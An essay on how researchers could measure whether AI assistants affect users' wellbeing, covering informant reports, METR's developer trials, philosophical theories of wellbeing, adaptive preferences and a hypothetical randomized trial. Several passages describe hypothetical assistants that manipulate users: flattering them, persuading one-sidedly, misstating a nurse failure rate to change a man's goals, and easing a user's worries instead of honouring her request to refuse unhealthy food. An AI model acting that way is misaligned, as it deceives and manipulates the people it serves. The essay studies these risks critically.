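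A higher answer to a factual question, such as how many hours someone sleeps, does not always mean greater wellbeing. A father who sleeps an hour less because of a new baby may be happier than he has ever been. Factual answers are most useful when the fact matters in itself, such as whether someone has enough to eat, or when researchers want to know whether a change in someone's life could explain a different score.

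### Reports from friends and family

A friend can judge how someone is doing without using that person's private standards, so researchers can use the friend's rating as a second measurement. Across 44 samples with 8,897 people, self-ratings of wellbeing and ratings by others had an average correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for pleasant feelings, and lowest for unpleasant feelings. It was also higher when researchers used several informants and questionnaires with several items.

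Informants need to have known the person for some time, so a flatmate of two months would be a poor choice. In a study of 922 people in pairs of friends or partners, Schneider, Schimmack and Petrican found that agreement about life satisfaction increased over the first three years of a relationship, by which time it had reached at least 90% of its maximum. They estimated that maximum at only 0.34.

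These correlations are lower than one might hope, but both ratings contain errors. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) notes that there is no gold standard for testing either rating, which is why researchers look at how well the two agree. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings is the product of each one's correlation with actual wellbeing. Two equally accurate ratings with a correlation of 0.42 would then each correlate at about 0.65 with actual wellbeing, since 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42.

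An assistant can make the errors related. Suppose the woman's sister knows about the marriage mainly from what the woman tells her. When the woman starts to complain about not being listened to, the sister lowers her own rating too.

Related errors also make the ratings look more accurate than they are. In the example of the two equally accurate ratings, suppose that assistants add an error that each user shares with their informant, and that the variance of this error between pairs is half that of wellbeing. Agreement rises from 0.42 to 0.52, while each rating's correlation with actual wellbeing falls from 0.65 to 0.59. A researcher who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would think the data had improved. If an assistant instead raised everyone's ratings by 0.4 points, neither correlation would change, although both averages would be 0.4 points too high.

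Informants may also use an assistant themselves. Elon University's figure for American adult internet users who have had significant social or emotional exchanges with AI systems is 27%. If researchers drew three informants at random from that population, there would be a 61% chance that at least one had had such exchanges. The chance could be higher for a user's friends, because friends tend to resemble each other.

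A trial can guard against some of this. Participants can name several informants before they get the assistant, and researchers can ask each informant about their own use of AI. Researchers can also ask what informants have seen, such as whether the woman still laughs at dinner or has begun to cancel plans, instead of asking for an overall judgement that may repeat her own.

An informant the assistant has not influenced might still be the wrong judge. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* defines wellbeing as the match between a person's actual life and their ideal life. By that definition, the woman's wellbeing did fall when her ideal of a marriage rose. If her sister still gave her a 7, the sister's rating would be the mistaken one.

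### Behaviour, health records and the body

Researchers can also use measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as work attendance, doctor visits, medicines collected and heart rate. A pharmacy record doesn't change because someone's idea of an 8 out of 10 has changed. But an assistant can also influence what people do, and what they do is only loosely related to their wellbeing.

Suppose an assistant tells everyone with a headache to see a doctor. Visits go up, and some users discover an illness early while others waste a morning. If another assistant tells everyone not to worry, visits go down. The number of visits doesn't show whose health has improved. A company that counted advice taken as a benefit could have called the trial by Luettgau and colleagues a success, although the advice seems to have done little for people's wellbeing.

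An assistant might also cause changes that look good in isolation. Users who stop arguing with their partners may have learned to resolve disagreements, or they may have given up on the relationship and started confiding in the assistant. A count of arguments would fall either way. To interpret it, researchers would need to ask the couples how they felt, and would again be relying on the respondents' judgement.

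Bodily signals have the same difficulty. *The who and what of validation* describes an experiment in which people had an emotion aroused and then either accepted as valid or dismissed. Acceptance is roughly what a sycophantic assistant offers. When emotions were accepted, people's heart rate fell and their skin conductance rose, but their own ratings of how they felt, given on a dial, did not change significantly. When emotions were dismissed, heart rate also fell, skin conductance stayed about the same, and ratings became more positive. A researcher therefore could not use a slower pulse to distinguish acceptance from dismissal, or use skin conductance alone to tell whether people felt better.

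In the experiment by Patchitt and colleagues, participants' hearts beat more slowly during both the fast and the slow pulses than when the device was off. So the device affected the body, but the direction of the effect did not follow the speed of the pulse. Bodily measures do not depend on the words people use for their feelings, but a device or conversation that affects the body can still change those measures.

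Researchers also have to show that a signal is related to wellbeing, and they have mostly done this by comparing it with what people say. Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz, in *Subjective Well-Being*, followed 136 college students for a semester and found that self-reports correlated highly with other kinds of measures, including reports by family and friends, and that all of them seemed to reflect a single underlying quantity. This supports both kinds of measure, but these were students in the early 1990s, who had no AI assistant that could have changed their answers.

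Suppose researchers use data from before assistants existed to build an index of wellbeing from behaviour. They find that each extra hour a week with friends goes with a life-satisfaction rating 0.1 points higher. Later, an assistant leads its users to spend two more hours a week with friends, and the index rises by 0.2. If those users spend the extra time with their friends looking at their phones, the old relationship no longer holds and the index is too high. The researchers could update it by asking users how satisfied they are now. But if the assistant has also made users 0.4 points more generous in rating their lives, the updated index will include those 0.4 points.

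### Conversation records

Transcripts of conversations with the assistant are another source that needs no questionnaire. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. One of them, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, looked at how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back in those where Claude refused or disagreed.

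Outside researchers chose the questions, and Anthropic could review their work only on a few grounds, such as privacy and accuracy. However, Claude answers each question for every conversation, and the researchers see only the totals for each category. According to Anthropic, the wording of a question can lead Claude to put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because no person can read the conversations. So although these studies are independent of the company in important ways, they still depend on the model whose effects they examine.

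Even a perfect reader of the transcripts would have only what users typed, which leaves out the rest of their day unless they mention it. If a user has picked up the word "overwhelmed" from the assistant, it will appear in the transcript too. Users may also write more cheerfully to a cheerful assistant without feeling any better.

### Performance and what people believe about it

Tests of skill depend least on the respondent's view of their own life. If an assistant claims to have taught someone Spanish, an examiner can test that person's spoken Spanish without the assistant. Even if flattery has made the person think they are fluent, the examiner can still hear their grammatical mistakes.

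People's beliefs about an AI tool can differ from what researchers measure, and the clearest evidence comes from software development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reports in an update that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

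So a task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, while a developer would have believed it took about 48. These developers were experts doing familiar work, and they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. People are probably not much better at judging an assistant's effect on their marriage or peace of mind, which they can't measure with a clock.

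The analogy has limits, because the developers may have been right about a benefit other than speed. If AI made their work less tiring, they may have had better days even though the work took longer. In that case, the time they took would be a misleading measure of their wellbeing, even if it was recorded accurately.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because the trial lost many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

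Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates time savings of between 5% and 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate of 20% uses assumptions that the analyst chose to favour large savings.

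The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and developers who now say that AI saves them time may well be right. The slowdown is still good evidence that the original group misjudged the tools they had in early 2025. It is harder to establish whether people still overestimate the benefit. In a May 2026 survey, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, which would mean taking 67% less time (METR, 2026). The second trial's estimates are far smaller, but that trial involved different people and missed many of the most enthusiastic users, so the difference does not measure how wrong the survey respondents were.

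METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR suggests the staff may have had the earlier findings about perceived and actual productivity in mind. Knowing about a bias might help people correct for it, although the staff could also have overcorrected.

The second trial also ran into a problem that would affect wellbeing research. If a trial asked people to give up their assistant for three months and measured only their blood pressure and days off sick, the most attached users might refuse to take part. The trial would then miss the people whom the assistant may have helped or harmed most. No reporting effect can enter the blood-pressure readings, but the assistant would still have influenced the result by changing who was willing to take part.

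Even the recorded times became less reliable. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent carried it out. METR is now also analysing Claude Code conversations, comparing how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. METR found that such estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study. This is a useful check, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were twice as long as it should be, which would make the calculated time savings much too large.

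The table below compares these measures on the assumption that an independent institute collects the data where it can and that researchers compare users with a randomly assigned control group.

| Measure | Influence it avoids or reduces | Influence that remains | What it can miss about wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary reports | Changed standards for a good life; changed priorities; most errors of memory | Labels for feelings; expected answers | Satisfaction, meaning and anything beyond present mood |
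| Day reconstruction | Changed standards for a good life; changed priorities | Labels for feelings; memory of yesterday | Satisfaction, meaning and how typical the day was |
| Factual questions | Changed standards and priorities; most labels for feelings | Memory; what counts as an example; changed conduct | The quality of the time or activity counted |
| Reports by friends and family | The respondent's private standards, if informants judge independently | What the respondent tells them; informants' own use of AI | Private feelings and the respondent's own ideals |
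| Conversation records | Questionnaire wording; memory of past events, if users describe them as they happen | Words learned from the assistant; the judgement of the model reading the records | Life outside the conversation |
| Behaviour and health records | All reporting effects, if nobody relies on self-reports to compile them | Changed conduct; who agrees to take part | Whether the change in conduct did the person any good |
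| Bodily signals | Changed standards, priorities and labels | Direct effects on the body; the researcher's interpretation of the signal | Whether arousal or calm is welcome |
| Tests of skill without the assistant | Inflated self-assessment; changed standards | Changed effort or practice; who agrees to take part | Almost everything except the skill |

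## Which changes in a respondent should count as distortion

Even if every measure worked perfectly, an evaluator would still have to decide whether the woman's 6 is a mistake. Two other hypothetical users show why. One tells the assistant that her husband reads her messages and decides who she can see, and the assistant helps her recognize that he is abusing her. Her life satisfaction falls from 7 to 4. The other, a young man, wants to become a nurse and has good enough grades. The assistant persuades him that he would probably fail, so he stops wanting it, and his life satisfaction rises from 5 to 7.

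A then-test or a vignette might show that both users now judge their lives differently. Most people would say that the woman sees her life more clearly and that the man has lost something, but no test of scale use can establish that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes a similar point about mathematical models of people whose preferences change. An objectionable influence can seem desirable when the same model is given a different story. To call a change a distortion, an evaluator needs a view of what wellbeing is and of which influences on a person's judgement are acceptable.

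### What a changed standard means in each theory of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains that, on this view, pleasure is good for people whether or not they think it is. The woman who expects more of her husband is therefore worse off only if she feels worse. Her 6 is misleading if her evenings feel the same as they did last year, but if she now feels lonely at dinner, her wellbeing has fallen, however unreasonable her expectations are. For the abused woman, a hedonist would count her present distress and any relief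 after she leaves, but would give no value to the truth in itself.

How easily a standard can affect pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two accounts among the classical utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham thought that all pleasures share a pleasant quality of feeling. On the other account, which Henry Sidgwick stated best, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it finds it desirable. If Sidgwick's account is right, the quiet dinners stop being pleasures once the woman no longer likes them, even if the sensations are unchanged.

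The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone any experience they wanted without them knowing it wasn't real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake and concluded that something besides experience must matter. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from life if they value real achievements for their own sake, which would explain why the machine repels us even if only pleasure matters.

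The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness* lists many other philosophers who treat life satisfaction as central to wellbeing or identical with it. If they are right, the woman's new verdict may be part of her wellbeing and not just a report on it. She is worse off because she is less satisfied, even though her husband has not changed. There is a reporting effect only if she is as satisfied as before but picks a lower number. Similarly, Assistant B persuades its users that other people's lives are duller than theirs. If this really makes them more satisfied, B has done them good according to this theory, and calling B harmful assumes a different theory.

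Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The woman now wants her husband to listen more, and he doesn't. The young man has lost an unfulfilled desire, so a simple version of the theory implies that the assistant helped him. Derek Parfit's example of a drug shows what is wrong with counting desires this way. The drug gives no pleasure, but every morning it makes the user strongly want more, and the supply is free and unlimited, so the user fulfils one more desire every day. An assistant that made its users crave its company each evening, and then provided it, would score well for the same reason.

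Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as not wanting to be an addict. Others count what a person would want if they knew all the facts. This explains why the young man's contentment is suspect if he gave up nursing because of a false failure rate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry adds that a person benefits from the fulfilment of a desire only if they actually have that desire. So a desire theorist can question the young man's current desires, but can't easily say that he would benefit from a career he no longer wants.

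Objective-list theorists name things that are good for people besides pleasure and fulfilled desires, such as knowledge and friendship. The capability approach looks at what people are able to do and be. On both views, a person's survey answer is at most evidence of their wellbeing. The abused woman has gained knowledge and perhaps a real chance to leave, and the young man has lost an opportunity, whatever numbers they choose. Critics usually call such lists élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some theorists respond with a hybrid, in which an item on the list benefits only people who also enjoy or want it. The measurement would then depend again on the respondent's attitude, and so on the assistant's influence on it.

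### Contentment with too little

The case for distrusting the young man's 7 is older than AI assistants. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

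Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, the leading theorists of the capability approach, worry more about poverty and oppression. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that a hungry, homeless and sick person can still rank high in happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum applies the term "adaptive preferences" to people who do not want the capabilities on her list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their preferences. Serene Khader proposes a stricter definition, in which an adaptive preference must conflict with a person's basic flourishing, have formed in conditions bad for that flourishing, and be one the person probably would not have formed in better conditions.

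An assistant could contribute to this process by comforting someone in a miserable job so well that they stop looking for another, and their satisfaction would rise. The young man resembles Elster's fox, except that he could have reached the grapes and the assistant told him he couldn't. The woman who wants more listening has come to expect more rather than less, so the argument about adaptation does not show that her 6 is wrong.

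People's circumstances seem to shape their aspirations. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But she also cites David Clark, who reviewed the evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

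The main reply to Sen and Nussbaum is that their argument lets outsiders override what people say about their own lives. Khader herself warns that outsiders can blame a person's psychology for a lack of options, overlook a trade-off the person made, or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture. If the young man gave up nursing because his father needs care, an evaluator who sees only a lost ambition would misjudge him. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. It separates good preferences from bad ones by how the person who holds them appraises them.

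This reply is a stronger objection to interfering with the young man's choice than to discounting his answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe that he is worse off and also that nobody may interfere with his choice. An institute that declines to count his extra two points as a benefit is not interfering, but a developer who redesigned the assistant to push him back towards nursing would be. Still, evaluators who may discount answers can discount the ones they dislike, so they should state their criteria before they see the results. They also should not expect to correct the numbers, because, as Robeyns notes, researchers can sometimes find signs of adaptation in large datasets but can't always remove it.

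### Sumner's test for a verdict with authority

In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner (1996) closely connects wellbeing with life satisfaction. He tries to let people judge their own lives without accepting every judgement they make. According to Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, Sumner requires a person's satisfaction to be informed, so it can't rest on false beliefs about parts of life that clearly matter to them. He also requires it to be autonomous, so it can't come from such things as indoctrination or exploitation, which may have "artificially lowered or distorted" the standards people use.

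The usual example for the first condition is a businessman who dies happy, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children only pretended to love him, and his partner was stealing from the firm. Sumner does not claim that the man's life went badly. If the man had learned the truth, he might have called his life a farce or said it was great anyway, and Sumner thinks the choice "is surely up to us". A person is informed enough when no further information would change their verdict on their life.

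Now suppose the assistant both informs and persuades. It tells the abused woman, correctly, that reading a partner's messages and cutting them off from friends are common forms of control. It also tells her every evening that she deserves better, and it never asks about anything that might count in the marriage's favour. If everything it says about her husband is true, her answer of 4 may well be informed. It is harder to say whether the answer is autonomous, because nobody coerced her but the assistant repeated the same conclusion for months. Petersen notes that Sumner did not fully develop the autonomy condition, so Sumner's theory does not settle how much repetition amounts to indoctrination.

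A trial could separate the effect of facts from the effect of persuasion. Researchers might recruit people with troubled marriages and randomly assign them to no assistant, an assistant that only supplies facts, or one that supplies the same facts and adds persuasion. If average marital satisfaction was 7 with no assistant, 5 with facts alone and 4 with facts and persuasion, the facts would have lowered satisfaction by two points and the persuasion by one more. But the drop caused by persuasion need not be a distortion. Some people dismiss uncomfortable facts until someone presses them, so persuasion may have helped them understand what they already knew.

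Petersen also imagines a man who points a toy gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. You thought the gun was real, so your terror rested on a false belief, and Sumner would have to deny that you were badly off at the time. Petersen finds this implausible. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly convinces a woman that her husband despises her, her judgement of the marriage is uninformed, but her misery is real. An evaluator who uses Sumner's conditions should apply them to overall judgements such as life satisfaction, and should not discount bad feelings because they came from a false belief.

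Another difficulty is that a person can give several informed verdicts on the same period. Petersen describes someone who learns the truth about an earlier part of their life and decides it was bad, then grows older, acquires other values and decides it was good. Sumner gives no rule for choosing between these verdicts. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. The worry for someone evaluating an assistant is that an informed user's verdict can keep changing because the assistant keeps changing the user's values.

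### Everyone has been shaped by someone

Other people influence the standards that every respondent brings to a survey. Parents teach children what a family dinner is like, and friends compare boyfriends. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives many examples of values changing in ordinary life, such as people becoming more conformist after joining the police or adopting local values after moving abroad. If influence alone made an answer unreliable, surveys could not measure anyone's wellbeing, and it would be unfair to object only when the influence comes from software.

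The objection is right that there is no pure standard to go back to. However, a control group evens out the effects of upbringing but not those of the assistant, and the assistant has helped to set the standard by which respondents evaluate it. Likewise, a school that taught its pupils to expect very little could get excellent ratings from them, and an independent survey would not correct for that either.

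Assistants may nevertheless differ from parents and schools in four ways, each of which depends on the particular system.

The scale of an influence is the easiest criterion to check. A mother shapes a few children, while a popular assistant talks with millions of people, some of them every day. A small tutoring program that pupils use for ten minutes a week reaches too few people, for too little time, to have influence on that scale.

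When a single source influences everyone, the errors also don't average out. Suppose friends and family have shifted the standards of each of 1,000 people by some random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the shifts are independent and average zero, they typically move the group's mean by only about 0.016 points. If one assistant shifts everyone by 0.1 points, the mean moves by 0.1 however many people take part. Using several brands of assistant may not help much. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) reports an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans either discussed policy with one of six leading models or talked about travel. The six models influenced people's opinions in quite similar ways, but these were opinions on subjects such as tax, and the standards people use to judge a marriage may respond differently.

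Developers also adjust assistants repeatedly to score better on some measure, and whether this makes the influence on users worse depends on the measure. Training an assistant to give correct medical facts gives less reason to worry about its users' standards than training it on how satisfied those users say they are. Parents and advertisers have aims too, but a parent can't test thousands of versions of a conversation and keep the most effective.

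The last difference is concealment. People usually know that they are talking to an AI, but they may not know what its developer rewarded or what hidden instructions it follows. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, could not have known from the screen that researchers had altered the chatbot's internal activity. A company that publishes its assistant's instructions and training aims conceals less, although few users will read them.

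None of these features proves that an influence is bad. A national campaign against smoking has scale, one source and careful testing, though its aim is public. Evaluators have more reason to examine the influence of an assistant with all four features, but they still need some test of whether the changes it causes are acceptable.

### Tests of acceptable change

One option is to ask people whether they would accept particular changes, such as expecting more of their partner, before they start using the assistant and it can influence their answers. Agreeing to use the assistant is not enough, since someone who wants help with sleep has not agreed to revise their view of their marriage. But people can refuse changes that would do them good. The abused woman might have rejected any assistant that could turn her against her husband. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves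 its user's original preferences so faithfully that it encourages the unhealthy thoughts he started with. Pettigrew's example is a person who prefers life without children but, after adopting, would prefer being a parent. He doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have such a tight grip on later decisions.

Researchers could instead ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. This allows for growth nobody could have foreseen, but it fails when the influence that changed people also made them approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Instead of refusing them, the assistant, which was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, eases her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

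Asking Alice what she *wants* to want would not solve the problem. Pettigrew points out that when people's preferences change, their preferences about which preferences to have often change too. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) uses an example from Marilyn Friedman. A wife raised to value obedience does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she did not feel so disobedient. That wish comes from her upbringing, while her reluctance may be more her own. Similarly, the young man may say he is glad he gave up nursing because he still believes he would have failed, so his approval adds little evidence. Regret would be more informative because it would have appeared despite the assistant's influence.

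In a stricter version of this test, people are first told how the assistant influenced them. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they depend on covert influence, an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he admitted that he says so only because he can't reach them. By contrast, someone who knows that a career is out of reach and deliberately develops other interests can acknowledge why their preferences changed. Colburn (2015) extends the idea to wellbeing in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, arguing that satisfying a preference makes a life go better only if the preference has no such hidden explanation.

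Researchers could show the young man that the assistant exaggerated the failure rate and left out everyone who had succeeded, then ask him again. If he decides to apply after all, his earlier contentment depended on not knowing. But disclosure does not always undo an influence, as Valins's experiment with false heartbeats showed. It can also push people too far the other way. The abused woman, for example, might abandon a correct belief out of embarrassment that a chatbot suggested it. Often nobody can fully explain the influence, since a changed standard may come from hundreds of conversations. Colburn's premise is also disputed. *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) argues that he fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence.

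The remaining test is whether people's beliefs are true, regardless of what they approve of. It works well in the two opening cases, because the husband really is controlling and the young man could have become a nurse. It also detects the false beliefs that sycophantic assistants can encourage. But an assistant can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. It could tell the young man true stories, but only about nurses who burned out. The test also can't settle how much he should value a calm life compared with an ambitious one, because neither preference is a factual error.

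Kroner Dale and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing the assistant with a process that people have reason to trust. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, talk in small groups with people who may disagree, and question experts. Across policy topics, conversations with AI tended to move opinions in the same direction as four such polls with 2,460 participants. Unlike some of the polls, the conversations did not bring opponents closer together. The researchers also warn that an assistant could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

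For personal questions, a counsellor or a group of people in similar situations might take the place of the poll. If the young man had heard from nurses who stayed as well as nurses who left, and still preferred a quieter life, there would be little reason to call his 7 a distortion. If he had heard only from those who left, later learned that he had been told one side, and still didn't want to apply, the tests would give different results. His beliefs would be true and he would approve of the change knowing how it happened, but he might never have wanted a quieter life if the assistant had told him both sides.

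## Reading measures that disagree

Researchers who combine an independent survey with outside measures will often get results that seem to conflict. In a hypothetical trial, an outside institute randomly gives half of 2,000 adults an assistant for six months. At the end, both groups rate their own lives and the life of an invented person, report their feelings during the day, and count the hours they spent with friends that week. Friends or relatives of 600 people in each group also rate how those people are doing.

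| Measure in the invented trial | Assistant group minus control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | +0.25 SD | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Rating of the invented person (anchoring vignette) | +0.15 SD | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Momentary affect | 0.00 SD | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| Informants' ratings | 0.00 SD | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| Time with friends | −24 minutes a week | −56 to +8 minutes |

One standard deviation (SD) is 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale for both life satisfaction and the vignette, so people with the assistant rated their own lives 0.5 points higher than the control group did, and the invented person's life 0.3 points higher.

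### What each result rules out

The rise in life satisfaction is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it can't be explained by happier people choosing the assistant, because the assistant was assigned at random. The rise could still be any mixture of a gain in wellbeing and a change in how people report it.

Both groups read the same description of the invented person, so the assistant has changed how its users judge or imagine other people's lives. The whole 0.25 is a gain in wellbeing only if users still judge their own lives as they would have without the assistant. If they now judge their own lives more generously by the same 0.15, the gain is 0.10. Assuming the two ratings are uncorrelated, the interval for that gain runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the true gain could be zero.

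The result for momentary affect makes an average change in daily feelings larger than 0.09 unlikely. Whether this is evidence against a real gain in life satisfaction depends on how much affect usually rises with it. If real improvements raise affect half as much as life satisfaction, a real gain of 0.25 in life satisfaction would have raised affect by about 0.13, which is outside the interval. A real gain of 0.10 would have raised affect by only 0.05, which this trial could easily have missed.

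If the whole gain were real, informants who judged as accurately as the respondents would also have given ratings 0.25 higher. The informants' interval excludes 0.25 but includes 0.10. This evidence against the whole gain being real is weaker than it looks, because friends may take months to notice a change and may never see some changes, such as making peace with an old career decision.

Time with friends fell slightly, so extra company is unlikely to explain the higher life satisfaction. The assistant may have taken up some evenings that users would have enjoyed more with friends, or users may have skipped a few outings they didn't want to go on. The drop could also be due to chance.

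The results suggest that the assistant improved its users' lives slightly, if at all, and that more than half of the rise in their answers is probably a reporting effect. A hedonist would see no detectable benefit, since users feel about the same as they would have without the assistant. Someone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction might accept a larger gain than 0.10, but only if users really are more satisfied.

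### How large a reporting effect would have to be

The estimate of 0.10 assumes that users' standards for themselves moved exactly as far as their standards for the invented person. A sensitivity bound avoids that assumption. Researchers calculate how large the reporting effect would have to be to overturn the result, then judge whether an effect of that size is plausible.

The difference in answers is the sum of the effect on wellbeing and the reporting effect, so

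*effect on wellbeing = 0.25 − reporting effect*

A reporting effect of 0.25 would cancel the finding. That is half a point, as if one in two users had answered one point higher than they would have by their old standard. A larger effect would reverse the finding, so at 0.35 the assistant would have made its users worse off by 0.10. An effect of only 0.16 would make the remaining gain statistically indistinguishable from zero, because 0.16 is the lower end of the interval for life satisfaction.

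The vignette allows a second version of the bound. Let *k* be the size of the shift in how users judge themselves, divided by the size of the shift in how they judge the invented person. Then

*effect on wellbeing = 0.25 − 0.15k*

If *k* is 1, the gain is 0.10. The gain disappears when *k* reaches about 1.7 and becomes a loss of 0.05 when *k* is 2. A value above 1 is plausible, since people talk to an assistant mostly about their own lives. But *k* could also be below 1, for instance if the assistant encourages users to think kindly of strangers.

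Experiments suggest which reporting effects are plausible. The sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.20 in social satisfaction. Even if all of that was a reporting effect, it concerned only one part of life. If relationships make up a third of people's overall judgement, the effect on life satisfaction in the invented trial would be about 0.05. In the medical literature, the typical recalibration was 0.22, although that figure ignores direction and includes some random error.

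No single one of these shifts would cancel a finding of 0.25, but the largest would reduce it to 0.03. The sycophantic assistant lowered answers relative to the neutral one, and a reporting effect in that direction would make the invented trial underestimate the gain. The vignette suggests an overestimate instead, since users became more generous. The invented trial also lasted six months, compared with three weeks for the sycophancy trial, so a larger shift is possible. The researchers could reasonably say that a gain is more likely than a loss, but they shouldn't put its size at 0.25.

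### Four patterns and their rival explanations

If life satisfaction, mood, informants' ratings and time with friends all rise while vignette ratings stay the same, people's lives have probably improved. The rival explanation is that the assistant influenced each measure separately. Users may have learned to describe their feelings in kinder words, given their friends a more cheerful account of their lives, and gone out more because the assistant told them to. Participants who expected to benefit may also have given higher ratings on several questions.

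Measures moved together in a trial by Zhao, Kraut, Yang and colleagues, in which participants gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Afterward, they scored lower on loneliness than the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They had also met more people in person and spent more time socializing, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A lower standard for company could explain the loneliness scores but not the extra meetings. Expectations could have contributed, because participants knew they had given up AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using it (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They may have kept up their new contacts, or the break may have changed how they judged their social lives.

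When only the overall judgement rises, as in the invented trial, a reporting effect is an obvious possible explanation. But users may also have found more meaning in their lives without feeling happier from hour to hour, or the other measures may have been too imprecise to detect a small gain. Ratings of separate parts of life can help explain the rise. If satisfaction with work, health and relationships hasn't changed, users may be giving more weight to whatever was already going well. If every rating has risen, including ratings of things the assistant never discussed, users may be rating everything more generously.

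A rating that rises while conduct or health worsens is more worrying. If users in the invented trial also slept forty minutes less each night, the assistant may have made them content with a worse life. But some of them may have given up the sleep to finish a degree, and think it was worth it. Most users may also have gained a little and slept as before, while a minority slept very badly. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the people whose ratings rose also lost sleep. Users' approval doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. In its account of conversations that could undermine people's own judgement, Anthropic notes that users tend to view them favourably.

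The woman with the evening conversations fits the remaining pattern, in which the rating falls while conduct stays the same. She may have raised her standard, her evenings with her husband may have become less enjoyable, or she may have recognized something that was wrong all along, as the abused woman did. A diary could show whether dinners with her husband now feel worse. If they feel the same, and she also rates a fictional marriage like her own lower than she did before, a raised standard is the most likely explanation. Neither test could show whether a new belief about her husband is true, so someone would have to find out what he actually does.

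### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a study of Claude users. According to Anews, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. On a five-point scale, their average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge didn't change significantly. Anthropic calls the study observational and says it can't tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both.

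This survey was not independent. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* explains that Anthropic paid the participants and that a version of Claude interviewed them. Diario TI's *Anthropic* adds that the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and that people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. The two capability averages come from the same 624 people, so dropout can't have produced the fall by changing who answered, though capability may have changed differently among the people who left. All the participants were already using Claude in March, so any influence it had on their standards before then is part of the baseline.

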